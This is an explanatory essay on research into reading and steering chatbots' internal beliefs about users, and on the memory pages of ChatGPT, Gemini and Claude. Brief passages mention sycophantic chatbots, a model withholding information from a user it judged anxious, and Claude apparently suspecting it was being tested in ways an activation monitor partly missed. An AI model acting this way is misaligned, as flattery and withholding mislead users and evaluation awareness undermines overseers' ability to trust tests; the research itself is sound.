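Chen's team argued, as Viégas and Wattenberg had before them, that an instrument can be useful without being precise. The user study gives this some support. Although the dashboard's readings were often wrong, participants used it to discover that the chatbot gave women shorter answers. This worked because the controls don't depend on the readings. A user who pins "female" and gets a shorter answer has learned something about the chatbot, even if the dashboard's earlier reading was wrong.

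The readings themselves are harder to defend in this way. Users know their own age and gender, so they will spot a wrong value, but they can't tell when the dashboard correctly shows "adult" while the chatbot is writing for a child. The word "imprecise" also obscures that errors may affect some groups more than others. If the lower accuracy for women is real and not an accident of a small sample, women would have to correct the dashboard more often than men to get the same service. People outside its two gender categories could never correct it.

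The argument for imprecise instruments also depends on corrections working. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested this with several models, in conversations where users had stated their demographic group but also mentioned things stereotypically associated with another. The models mostly kept track of what the user had said, but for a number of groups the stereotypes still shifted the internal representation. Steering with the probes' weights very effectively moved the representation back to the stated group. However, the models' answers to indirect questions generally didn't improve, and they mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. On a dashboard built this way, a user could correct the value and see the right one appear, but still get answers meant for a different group.

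This result doesn't strictly contradict TalkTuner's 93% to 100%. The TalkTuner team used control probes and tested whether answers shifted in the intended direction, while *Reading Between the Prompts* tested whether steering could overcome a stereotype already present in the conversation. The second test is closer to the situation of a user who objects to what the dashboard shows, since its errors will usually come from something the user wrote.

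### What came after TalkTuner

The Harvard group addressed one limit of the work, its reliance on a single model, by finding similar evidence of a user model in several other open-weight chatbots. In 2025 Viégas and Wattenberg also took the prototype to a Berkman Klein Center workshop called "Behind the Black Box". Participants complained that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that such interfaces can simplify a system so much that they obscure it. Weaver reports that one of their proposals was to study real conversations as well as synthetic ones.

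The 2025 post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reused 600 of TalkTuner's synthetic conversations to train probes for the user's age in Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model. The aim was to find out how quickly the probes' reading changes when one person takes over the keyboard from another. Gemini 2.5 wrote 96 conversations for this test, in which the first two messages came from a user in one age group and the next three from a user in another. In half of them the first user announced the change ("My mom is taking over the computer"), and in the other half the new user just started typing.

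When the departing user announced that someone else was taking over, the probe switched to the right age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took an average of zero turns for adolescents and up to two for other age groups. In one conversation where an adult took over from a child without warning, the probe still rated "adolescent" most likely after the adult had begun writing.

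This is mostly good for a dashboard, because a stale reading would correct itself within a couple of messages. But the unannounced changes were abrupt. One conversation went from a teddy bear with a button eye to a memo about third-quarter deadlines. The author also found that the probes respond mainly to nouns typical of an age group, such as "dinosaurs" or "retirement", so the experiment may have measured how quickly the vocabulary changed. An adult helping a child with dinosaur homework would be a harder case.

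Steering worked less convincingly on this model than on LLaMa2Chat. When the author steered it toward "child" and asked for tips on managing money, its answer included advice to pay off high-interest debt first. Without steering, its answers to a question about the user's age group were "child" far too often, whoever the user was. Steering it toward the correct group made these answers more accurate, so the vectors had some connection to what the model could report.

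### From the user to the chatbot

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research into how neural networks work internally, cites the dashboard idea as one way to help users judge how far to trust a chatbot. It suggests a dashboard could also display warnings when features relevant to safety become active. Most later prototypes for ordinary users likewise display what Viégas and Wattenberg called the System Model, which concerns the chatbot's own character.

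In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a dashboard for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation. The dashboard uses the model's activations to estimate how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic the chatbot will be, and shows the result as a colored wheel. In a study with 80 people, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze. Those who had the wheel trusted their chatbot more but didn't revise their designs any differently, which is a mixed result for a tool meant to help people catch problems.

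A second version updates the wheel at every turn of the conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used Llama-3.1-8B and six traits, including sycophancy and "romanticness". For each trait, they averaged the model's activations over replies that showed the trait, did the same for replies that showed its opposite, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a vector *v*. The score for a new conversation is

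*s* = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|²,

where *a* stands for the activations at the end of the user's latest message. The score is thus available before the chatbot has written a word of its reply.

The researchers assigned 246 people to a plain chat, a fixed wheel or the updating wheel. Participants read the system prompt and predicted how the chatbot would behave, then talked to it and rated what they had seen. Both wheels improved participants' judgments by about 0.36 standard deviations and reduced their overconfidence. The updating wheel outperformed the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations.

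This study is much stronger than TalkTuner's, with a proper control group and 13 times as many people. It is good evidence that ordinary users can learn something from activations, but only about a chatbot's traits. Users have little independent knowledge of how sycophantic a chatbot is, so a display can tell them a lot. They already know their own age, so a display of the chatbot's model of them would need to show whether the chatbot has it right and how it uses that information. The validation also has a familiar weakness. The scores closely tracked the intensity of each trait (*R*² of at least 0.90), but the researchers had set that intensity by telling the model to show the trait at a level from 1 to 10. Sycophancy may be easier to detect in a chatbot that was told to be sycophantic than in one that drifts into it, much as a role-played pensioner is easier to recognize than a real one.

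Few dashboards of the user model have followed the first one. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, from November 2026, compares eleven interfaces to the internals of neural networks. Only three of them, TalkTuner and the two wheels, are for lay users. TalkTuner is the only one of the eleven that displays information about the user.

The paper's own proposal, the Latent Mirror, would extend TalkTuner from a single conversation to months or years of data, which might include phone use and household devices as well as chats. A user would start from a complaint instead of a list of attributes. She might ask why the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks, and the system would search her history for internal features linked to the pattern. She could then suppress the inferred illness behind it and compare the new answers with the old ones. Unlike TalkTuner's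 percentages, this would show her which assumption lies behind a particular answer, and it wouldn't limit her to four attributes chosen in advance.

Nobody has built the Latent Mirror, and the paper presents it as speculation. Methods that describe activations in words can produce explanations that the model's computation doesn't support. The paper also warns that a user model this detailed would be valuable to advertisers. It proposes giving users the same rights over these internal representations as over other personal data, including the right to have them corrected or erased.

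## How can one tell that a readout shows the belief the assistant acts on?

A readout should show what the assistant believes about the user, even when the belief is wrong, which makes it hard to test. Researchers can ask volunteers for their age or job, as the TalkTuner study did to score its probes on real people, but they have no such record of what a model believes. They have to infer the belief from the model's behavior and check the readout against that inference.

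### Revealed belief

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce identify the beliefs about a user that a model acts on by appending a question to a conversation and looking at what the model's answer takes for granted. If the question is "Where can I renew my driver's license?" and the answer names a renewal center in Tokyo, the model has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The question doesn't mention nationality, so a model that avoids commenting on people's nationality will usually still answer.

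To find the revealed belief, the team has the model write several such answers. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the attribute each answer assumes, with "none of the above" as one option. Because the order of the options can affect the judgment, the team shuffles them, repeats the question and averages the probabilities. The revealed belief is the value with the highest average.

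Choosing the questions is hard because a question can create the belief it is meant to reveal. When the team asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found only two requests without a heavy bias: an invented Wikipedia infobox about the user and an invented obituary. Both worked only for gender, and only for the smaller of the two models they studied. It is also unclear how far such a result generalizes. A model may have to choose "he" or "she" to write an obituary, but its advice about a broken laptop may not depend on the user's gender.

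### Consistency and control

Choi and colleagues set two tests for a readout. *Consistency* means the readout matches the revealed belief, and so predicts the assumptions behind the model's later answers. *Control* means that if researchers change the activations until the readout shows something else, the model's later answers change to match. For example, if they change the readout from "female" to "male", the model's suggestions for a formal event should change from women's clothes to men's.

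A readout can match the assistant's answers without showing the belief behind them, because activations contain a lot of information that the model may never use. A probe could respond to a mention of grandchildren while the model bases its advice on something else that tends to occur in the same conversations. The readout would then predict the answers fairly well, but they wouldn't change if a user corrected it.

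Even a readout that passes both tests may not have found the model's "true" representation of the user. The Transluce team notes that such a representation may not be well defined, and settles for predicting the model's behavior under a wide range of changes. That is probably enough for users, since the model's answers are what affect them.

Researchers can also create the missing record by training a known belief into a model. Cywiński and colleagues did this with the user's gender, and found that internal readouts helped an auditor guess it but sometimes indicated both genders.

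### How Transluce trained its decoder

The decoder learns from synthetic examples covering 80 user attributes, such as marital status or how often someone exercises. Each example starts with a system prompt that reveals the attribute, for instance that the user exercises a few times a month. The user then asks a question for which that attribute matters, such as "How many calories should I be eating per day?"

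The team kept an example only if the model's answer showed that it had used the information, and if the model assumed the right value more often with the system prompt than without it. The second condition was needed because models have defaults. Llama, for example, tends to assume that people live in the United States. This left 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Two stronger models checked the examples again and wrote questions about each one, such as which nationality the model assumed the user had, along with the answers.

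The decoder begins as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of question marks followed by one of these questions. The team inserts the activations it recorded from the model into the question-mark positions and trains the decoder until it gives the right answer.

The recorded activations come only from the user's question, not from the system prompt. The question "How many calories should I be eating per day?" contains no clue about exercise, so the decoder can succeed only if the model carried the clue forward from the system prompt while processing the question. Counting the question's words wouldn't help, which makes this a better test than TalkTuner's synthetic conversations, where Garg's word counts did about as well as the probes.

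A decoder also has a practical advantage over linear probes, which need separate training for every attribute. The decoder could answer questions about six attributes withheld from its training, including gender and religion. In most tests it did at least as well as asking the model itself an open question.

### Results on real conversations

One test of the decoder used PRISM, a collection of conversations with real people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. For the 8B model, the decoder matched participants' actual gender 61% of the time, while the model's answers when asked directly matched it 56% of the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

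That difference suggests that the decoder picks up what the model believes about the user, including its mistakes. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM participants' actual genders. Researchers commonly train probes on people's real attributes, and this result suggests that such probes partly measure something other than the model's belief.

But 73% is not high for an attribute with two common values. At that rate, a dashboard would show the wrong belief more than a quarter of the time. The figure also leaves out conversations where the infobox and the obituary disagreed, which are those in which the model's view of the user was least settled.

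For the 70B model, the decoder identified participants' actual gender 47% of the time, against 26% for an open question and 6% for a multiple-choice one. The comparison uses actual gender because the team found no unbiased way to reveal this model's belief. If men and women were about equally common in the data, always answering "male" would do as well as the decoder. The direct questions worked strikingly badly. A model guessing between "male" and "female" would be unlikely to score as low as 6%, so this one was probably avoiding both answers.

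Choi and colleagues suggest that asking a model may become less reliable as models become more capable. They may be right, but two sizes of one 2024 model are weak evidence, and models' answers about gender are unusually guarded. Multiple-choice questions about other attributes often worked well with the 8B model.

### Reading well and steering badly

To test whether the decoder could be used to control the model, the team wrote ten questions about the user and the answers they wanted the decoder to give, such as "Lebanon" for someone the model took to be Swiss. They adjusted the recorded activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to give those answers. They then put the adjusted activations back into the model and looked at what it wrote.

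The result depended on which activations the decoder used. One version used activations from every layer, and when its reading changed, the model's behavior mostly changed to match. Another used only those from layer 15, near the middle of the 8B model. It was about as accurate as the all-layer version, and its reading also changed to the new value, but the model's answers changed much less.

One likely reason is that by layer 15, in the middle of the network, the model has already copied information from the user's words to later parts of the text, and the edit doesn't change those copies.

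The procedure also optimizes the decoder's answer rather than the model's. Many small changes may make the decoder report "Lebanon", and some of them may have no effect on the model. This seems to be part of the explanation, since a third version failed to steer the model even though it read from every layer. That version used the quantities that the attention mechanism works with instead of the main activations.

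A separate experiment supports using the one-layer decoder for readouts. The team traced which neurons made the model assume a particular country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up the France neurons, the model became more likely to name France as the user's country, and the decoder's reading for France rose too. The one-layer decoder tracked these changes as well as the all-layer version did, although neither had been trained on such edits.

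### Could the decoder be guessing from the text?

A decoder is a language model with knowledge of its own, so it can give a plausible answer without having found the belief. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method that Transluce's decoder builds on, using questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The decoder answered 64% correctly on average when given Llama's activations, and the same Llama model also scored 64% when given only the original text. With a second model, Ministral, the decoder scored 61% from the activations, while the model scored 68% from the text alone.

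Another model learned to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and answers based on its reconstructions were about as good as the decoder's in most categories. When the decoder had learned facts that the model under study hadn't, it often used them to answer.

Li and colleagues didn't study user models, but the problem applies to them too. Suppose a user mentions eating kimchi stew for breakfast. A decoder that can recover the word "kimchi" from the activations might infer from it that the user is Korean. Because the decoder started as a copy of the model, it will tend to make the same inference as the model and pass the consistency test without having located any belief about the user.

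The neuron experiment is the best answer to the worry that a decoder only guesses from the user's words. Those words stayed the same while the activations changed, and the decoder's reading changed along with the model's answers. A guess based on the text alone would not have changed. The experiment covered three countries in one small model, so it shows that a decoder can track a belief but doesn't show that decoders usually do.

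### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues trained a readout for reading and control at the same time. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, looks for a short list of numbers that contains what the model believes about the user and can also put that belief into another copy of the model. It works as follows:

1. The researchers show a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the results. For each attribute this gives a set of probabilities, such as 80% "male" and 20% "female".
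2. One copy of the model, the teacher, processes the conversation alone. The researchers record its activations at the last word, at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B these are 4,096 numbers.
3. A matrix *A* compresses them into 128 numbers, the user vector.
4. Another copy, the student, gets a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A second matrix, *B*, turns the user vector back into 4,096 numbers and adds them to the student's activations.
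5. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the student's answers match the probabilities from the first step. Both copies of the model stay frozen.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *b*(*v*) · ln(*b*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)),

where *b*(*v*) is the probability from the first step for a value *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's probability, and the sum runs over all the values of the attribute. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the target is 80% "male" and 20% "female" and the student answers 50–50, *D* is about 0.19. The student knows nothing else about the conversation, so it can only reduce this number by using the user vector.

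The compression loses little. Linear probes recovered the model's beliefs from the user vector with a score of 0.67 for Llama, compared with 0.70 from the full activations and about 0.32 from random vectors. (The score, macro-F1, gives rare and common categories equal weight, and its maximum is 1.)

To change a belief, the researchers averaged the user vectors for each of two values of an attribute, such as "male" and "female", and added the difference between the averages to the activations through *B*. Ordinary steering does the same with the full activations. The table shows how often each method flipped the model's multiple-choice answers to the intended value, across 86 pairs of values.

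| Model | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage is large for Llama and smaller for the other two. On Qwen, a random push flipped more than a quarter of the answers, so the user vector probably explains only part of the 51%.

Interventions that targeted one of the model's beliefs about the user in Llama also flipped the other twelve 37% of the time on average. Someone who corrected her income on a dashboard built this way could unknowingly change what the model assumes about her education or politics.

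Some attributes may not be separate inside the model. In all three models, four changes pointed in almost the same direction: from malicious to benign, from skeptical of AI to trusting, from intolerant of errors to tolerant, and from hostile to conversational. Their average similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical. Separate dials for these four attributes would therefore mostly show the same thing. A user who honestly says she doesn't trust AI answers might also move the model toward treating her as hostile.

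Another weakness is that the method counts answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as beliefs, both in the data it learns from and in the flips in the table. These questions are close to the direct questions that did so badly for the larger Llama in the Transluce study, although here the models seldom refused to answer. The evidence from ordinary answers is a few examples, such as a changed film recommendation, and an experiment in which changing the model's belief about the user's intent changed how often it refused harmful requests. The 78% therefore can't replace Transluce's control test, which mostly used the model's free-form answers.

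### Stated traits and real conversations

The same study gives reason to doubt a common shortcut in building probes, which is to train them on explicit statements about the user. The researchers put statements such as "Hi! I don't have much money" in front of ordinary requests and trained probes on the activations. The probes for Llama scored 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. The drop was almost the same for the other two models. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements.

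The drop in accuracy may look steeper than it is, because the correct answer is whatever the user stated in the explicit examples but the model's own multiple-choice answer in natural conversations. Still, a model that has just read "I don't have much money" may well represent income differently from one that has inferred it over ten messages about rent and bus fares.

### Descriptions that nobody asked for

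Unlike all these readouts, natural language autoencoders don't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. In this method, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to trace the Russian replies of Claude Opus 4.6, one language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and in Claude models the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions included traits that the context implied, such as the user's gender or occupation.

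The language-switching case also works as a small consistency test, because the language of a reply shows what the model assumed about the user. The team examined five transcripts in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers picked only transcripts with a switch, so the test doesn't show how often the descriptions would falsely predict one.

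Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions of this kind than to a decoder's answers to questions. Asking a decoder whether the model thinks the user is Russian already suggests an answer.

However, the descriptions often contain false details. They may quote sentences that aren't in the conversation, or name a particular king when the text only mentions his dynasty. Broad themes and claims that recur at several neighboring words are more reliable. A description can also miss something obvious. In one safety test, the team checked the descriptions at 50 randomly chosen words of each transcript for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, and found fewer than in Claude's written reasoning. If a dashboard sampled activations this way, the model could hold a belief that the dashboard didn't show.

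The tool also requires a lot of computation. It generates about 500 tokens (word pieces) for each activation it describes, so running it on every word of a long conversation is impractical. For now, it is better suited to investigating a puzzling transcript than to powering a display beside every chat.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make a decoder's answers easier to check. Their system has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts. For each word of the conversation, it passes only the 16 most active to the decoder, which must answer from those. Anyone who doubts an answer can look at the concepts behind it.

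The team left gender and age out of the training about users, then tested the decoder on both. After enough training on web text, it performed as well as a decoder with access to the full activations. So limiting the decoder's access does little harm to its performance here, at least on synthetic data.

The concepts help less than one would hope. For a user the model took to be a woman, they included words like "she" and "girl", which is reasonable support. For a user it took to be a man, they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the conversation. An expert might accept these names as traces of "male", but they would probably confuse an ordinary user.

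### From traits to beliefs about the topic

Most of these results concern traits such as gender, country or occupation, which are of little use to the novice in the safety-test example. Choi and colleagues define a user attribute to include knowledge of a particular fact, but they tested their decoder on traits.

Cheng and colleagues come a step closer by asking models to score assumptions such as whether the user is right and whether she knows more about the situation than the model does. But when they steered a model toward "the user wants objectivity", the effect on flattery was the opposite of what they had predicted. Being able to change a model's answers by steering an assumption therefore doesn't guarantee that the assumption's label predicts how the answers will change.

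An accurate readout can still leave a user misinformed if the model misses her misconception. In one of their examples, from a set of questions with false beliefs about cancer built in, a user asked about the time after her husband's colostomy, and Gemini gave her the full score of 1.0 for being right. If its activations contained the same assessment, even a perfect readout would have shown no misconception.

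Language models have also had trouble spotting misconceptions when that was their task. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) gave three models 50 questions and answers from a simulated student and asked for a summary of what the student knew. All three correctly identified the skills the student had mastered. Only OpenAI's o1 found any of the four misconceptions, and it found one, about negative numbers. Newer models may well do better, but the comparison suggests why beliefs are harder to identify than traits. A model has to work out a misconception from a pattern in a few wrong answers, whereas it can see a mastered skill in many correct ones.

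Kamdar's *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* is the most direct attempt to read a user's beliefs about a topic. It used probes on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and 121 facts that people often get wrong, such as whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. A second model played users who believed a claim about one of these facts, rejected it or were unsure. These users then talked about something else for three to six turns before returning to the claim. Kamdar tested the probes on facts that were not in their training data, so their accuracy doesn't come from memorizing individual topics.

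By Transluce's standards, though, the probes have passed neither test. Kamdar scored them against the simulated user's beliefs rather than the assumptions behind the model's answers. When he tried to steer the model by changing the belief, its answers didn't change reliably.

He also found a likely reason. For each fact, he computed the direction in the activations that separates users who believe it from users who reject it. These directions had little in common, with a typical similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. If that also holds for larger models, a single control for "the user believes this" won't work the way one for gender can. A decoder that takes questions in words seems more promising, since one could ask it about the Great Wall or the safety test without a new probe for each.

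Transluce's training method could in principle produce such a decoder. The system prompt would state that the user thinks few unsafe products pass the test, and she might ask whether to buy the product. But the assistant reveals what it thinks a user believes only if it answers different users differently. If it tells every user that nine in ten unsafe products pass too, one can't tell from its answers what it thinks this user believes. The training procedure would discard those examples and keep the ones where the assistant treats the novice and the expert differently.

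## What do the profile pages of commercial assistants show and leave out?

Probes and decoders are still research tools. People who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude get profile pages instead.

Profile pages list or summarize the notes that the product keeps about the user and puts into the model's context. A model writes these notes during the chat or later in the background. Without them, the model would retain nothing from one conversation to the next.

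Suppose the novice from the safety-test example once asked how such tests work, and the assistant saved the note "User is new to product testing". She can find that note on her profile page and correct it if she has since taken a course. But the page won't show how much the model, given that note, expects her to conclude from a passed test, or what it infers from the wording of her latest message, because both exist only in the model's activations.

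In Cahyono's experiment, for example, a profile page could have shown the note describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers, but not that DeepSeek V4 Pro was leaving out information because of that note.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes, called saved memories. These often went stale, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the June 2026 memory upgrade. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version builds on this process and also revises old memories, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

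The upgrade introduced a memory summary, a page of prose about the user's work, hobbies, travel and so on. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary can leave out minor details, anything drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't list one by one, and whatever is "unsuitable for the summary". It doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. So if an assumption is missing from the summary, the user can't tell whether ChatGPT never made it or made it and left it out.

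ChatGPT users can type a correction or highlight a passage to correct it. They can also select "Don't mention this again", but this only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the subject and doesn't delete the original source.

Removing a fact completely takes more work. Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget her divorce has to delete it from the summary and any saved memory, and delete every chat and file that mentions it, including archived chats. If her e-mail mentions it, she also has to disconnect the e-mail account. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

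Some answers also come with a list of sources that contributed to the personalization, such as a past chat or an e-mail. The list is in one way more useful than the summary, because it connects stored information to a particular answer. But OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor. Even with memory turned off, ChatGPT can still use context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

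Some users preferred the old list. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one explains that the explicit list had worked as a "lightweight configuration layer", which suggests that some users need exact wording that a summary can't provide. Users can switch back to the list where that option is available.

An assistant may not follow even an accurate profile page. A user whose summary lists her as vegetarian might still get recipes with meat. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, an upgrade to ChatGPT's memory raised recall of facts about the user from 67.9% to 82.8% and adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. The upgraded system still missed more than a quarter of the preferences tested.

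### Gemini

Google began rolling out a memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026), Keverenge reports that the page sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or remove details and look through a history of changes. Officially, only adults in the US with a paid Google AI plan have access, though Keverenge found the page on a free account outside the US. Some users had previously complained that they couldn't edit or delete individual memories, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026).

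Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, told Gemini to delete the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats she had, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. That is harmless with cats, but if the subject were a pregnancy or an illness, knowing that the user had deleted something about it would reveal most of what the user wanted to hide.

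Gemini also uses personal data that has not been turned into notes. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google white paper (Venkatachary, 2026), explains that when users connect apps such as Gmail and Google Photos, the system searches their e-mails and photos for relevant pieces and condenses these into the model's context. It does this because the data often exceeds what the model can read at once by orders of magnitude. If a user asks for restaurants near a hotel, the system can look up the booking and past restaurant reservations.

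Gemini can infer something about a user from a two-year-old receipt in their inbox while answering a question. Editing the memory summary doesn't remove the receipt, so a later search can find it again. Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to refer to the connected information it used, and advises users to ask if it doesn't.

Venkatachary lists several known failures, including that a user who corrects the assistant by saying "I don't usually eat steak" may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The white paper is from January 2026, before the summary page existed, so Google may have improved this since. Ellis explains that to remove everything, users must turn off Memory, delete their chats and turn off Keep Activity, which controls whether Google stores their Gemini activity.

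### Claude

Claude saves its notes as short files, one per topic, while the user is chatting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that the settings page lists every file and that users can read, edit or delete each one. This page is the most complete of the three because it shows the notes themselves rather than a summary.

By default, Claude doesn't save notes about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users who want it to remember a gluten allergy, for example, can allow such notes, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. Claude never saves certain facts, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

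These rules restrict what Claude saves, but not what it infers. A message about Ramadan recipes may well lead the model to infer that the user is Muslim, and that inference can shape the answer whether or not Claude saves it.

According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a chat no longer removes the notes made from it, though it did in the previous version of memory. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, so if a user deletes a note but keeps the chat, the same fact may come back unless she turns the search off.

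| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the page shows | A high-level summary that may omit details | A summary sorted into categories | Every saved note, by topic |
| How to correct it | Type a correction or highlight a passage | Edit the text or describe the change | Edit the note or tell Claude in a chat |
| What remains after deleting an item from the page | Chats, files and e-mails that mention it | Chats and data in connected apps | Chats, which Claude may search |

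Correcting a note on any of the three pages leaves its sources unchanged. This is reasonable, since few people would want an assistant to delete their e-mails whenever they correct a note. But the correction then works only as long as the product gives it priority over those sources.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

The best evidence on what such notes contain comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* by Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026). They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. The files from 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries, all from the older system of saved memories.

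Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers searched for a fixed set of phrases, so they may have missed a few requests in unusual wording, but not enough to change the result much.

The study found that 28% of the entries contained personal data under its reading of European law, and 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. ChatGPT's memory held health information for 35% of participants. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

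The researchers also found entries about the user's mental states in 52% of cases. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Of these entries, 73% concerned desires (including preferences and goals), while only 11% concerned beliefs and 7% knowledge.

The novice would need the entries about knowledge. One recorded that a user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was and had learned that it is a project management tool. An assistant could use a note like this to decide what to explain, and the user could easily correct it. But such notes made up only about 4% of the total (7% of 52%). The profile page of that period was much more likely to show what users wanted than what they knew.

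Dash and colleagues also built a tool that tries to prevent sensitive notes by rewriting a message before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged between 94% and 100% of the rewritten versions less revealing. But rewriting also leaves the assistant with less information about the person it is advising. Someone asking for herself may need to hear about withdrawal symptoms that a journalist asking the same question doesn't.

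### A grounded note can be false

The study's most reassuring figure is that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded" in what the user had said. This figure measures overlap between words:

overlap = words of the note that also occur in the user's text / all words of the note.

The average was 84% when the researchers compared each note with the user's full history, including earlier notes. It was 63% when they compared the notes with the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47% when they compared each note with the message that triggered it.

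When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." If "like" and "likes" count as different words, only one of the note's three words appears in the request. Across a hundred or more conversations, "user" and "likes" will probably appear too, which would raise the overlap to 100% without adding any evidence that this person likes Nirvana.

For a second, more informative measure, GPT-4o read the notes alongside the history and rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o didn't see. On this evidence, ChatGPT seldom made things up about its users.

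Even perfectly grounded notes could be false, because grounding only means that they follow from the available text. Venkatachary gives the example of a model that infers from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user enjoys heavy metal, when she bought them as a birthday present for her brother. Notes can also go out of date. Conversely, a note with weak support in the text can be true, since someone who asks for bands like Nirvana probably does like Nirvana.

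Dash and colleagues compared the notes with the chats but didn't ask the participants whether the notes were right. The study can show that ChatGPT mostly summarized what people said faithfully, but not how often it was mistaken about them. A profile page is valuable because the user knows things that aren't in the chats.

Whether a note is mistaken depends on whether it describes the world or the user's beliefs. "Unsafe products rarely pass the test" is false, but "User thinks unsafe products rarely pass the test" is true of the novice. Her assistant needs the second note to avoid misleading her. She is unlikely to correct that note, and she shouldn't until she learns that her belief is false.

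### An inference that changes the product

An assistant's guess about a user's age can affect her more than any note about her taste in music. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. At launch, the company said the system used signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. ChatGPT restricts some content, including graphic violence and sexual role-play, for accounts it predicts belong to minors. OpenAI chose to treat users as minors when it was unsure of their age.

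An adult whom the system has misclassified can check in her account settings whether the restrictions apply to her, and can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. Users have a clearer way to correct this inference than most others, because they can see its consequence and undo it.

But she has to provide sensitive new data to correct a guess she never asked for, whereas she can correct a memory page without proof. The stricter requirement is understandable, since many teenagers would falsely claim to be adults. She also doesn't learn which signals led to the error. And the process mostly helps adults mistaken for teenagers, because a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has little reason to report it.

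Correcting the age group doesn't necessarily correct the model's internal estimate of the user's age either. TalkTuner's probes read an age from the activations of a chatbot that had no age-prediction system. An adult with full access could still get answers written for a teenager if her messages sound like a teenager's.

### What European law gives users

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, made the donations to Dash and colleagues possible. It entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 17 entitles them in many cases to have their data erased.

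The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A note such as "User likes Nirvana" meets this definition if it is stored in an identifiable person's account, even though it contains no name or address. By the GDPR's standard, the share of ChatGPT's memories that are personal data is probably much closer to 100% than to the study's 28%.

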